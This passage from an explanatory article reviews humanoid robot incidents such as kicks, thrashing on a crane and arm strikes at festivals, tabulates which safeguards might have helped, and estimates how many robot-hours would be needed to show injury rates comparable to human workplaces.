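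An operator could hardly have prevented the kick. It takes perhaps one and a half seconds to notice the boy, press two buttons and wait for the robot to stop. In that time, a child hurrying forward at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres, so the operator would have had to react while the boy was still well outside the robot's reach. A solid barrier three metres from the robot would not have depended on the operator's reaction.

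In March 2026, another G1 injured a child with a swinging arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi Province, according to Lim, who does not describe the injury. Lim also says a robot left its track at China's "Robot Olympics" and hit a spectator. He dates this to May, but the first World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing in August 2025, so he may have the month wrong.

Two widely shared videos from 2025 show Unitree's larger H1. In February, an H1 lurched towards a festival crowd behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. In May, an H1 hanging from a small crane began thrashing its arms and legs and knocked over equipment while two men backed away. Balancing software moves the limbs to correct an error. If the feet carry no weight, the error remains, so the software may move the limbs harder and harder. That would explain the thrashing, but the video is not enough to confirm it.

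| Incident | What moved | Who could stop it | Safeguard most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival crowd, February 2025 | The whole robot | Staff beside it | The barrier, which was there |
| H1 on a crane, May 2025 | Arms and legs | The two men, from a safe distance | No balancing while the feet carry no weight |
| Robot games, 2025 | The whole robot | Probably its operator | A barrier along the track |
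| Figure's refrigerator, 2025 (alleged) | An arm | Unclear | A speed limit in the safety controller, and distance |
| Optimus in Miami, December 2025 | The whole robot, falling | A remote operator, if there was one | A controlled stop when the operator lets go |
| Shanxi festival, March 2026 | An arm | Probably staff with a remote | Empty space wider than the arm's reach |
| Xinjiang park, June 2026 | A leg | Staff with a remote, but too late | A solid barrier |

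In several of these cases, the most useful safeguard was a fence and a few metres of clear floor. These cost far less than the robot, so a show organiser has no good reason to leave them out. A family cannot put its robot behind a fence, so a household robot should not be able to perform a spinning kick. The maker can prevent this by limiting the speed of the legs, as long as the robot can still move them fast enough to recover from a stumble.

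### How little injury data exists

These incidents provide almost no evidence of how often humanoids hurt people. Videos mostly show dramatic accidents in front of a crowd, while a pinched finger in a private laboratory may never reach the press. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses and says he created an anonymous survey to collect them. Even a public register depends on press reports. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of Gruendel's claims and adds no measurements.

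Calculating an accident rate requires knowing how many hours the robots have worked near people. Agility's 65,000 hours are among the few published figures, but those robots worked behind barriers. Even if they had worked among people without injuring anyone, the true rate could be as high as one injury in about 22,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Private employers in the United States recorded about 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or one in roughly 83,000 hours of work. To show with the same confidence that a humanoid causes injuries no more often than that, a maker would need about 250,000 hours among people without an injury.

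A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would accumulate those hours in about a month. The evidence could come quickly once robots leave their workcells, but gathering it would put the first people who work beside them at risk. Makers could reduce that risk by starting with a few dozen robots, trained adults and low speeds, and by publishing every fall, failed stop and unplanned contact along with the hours worked.
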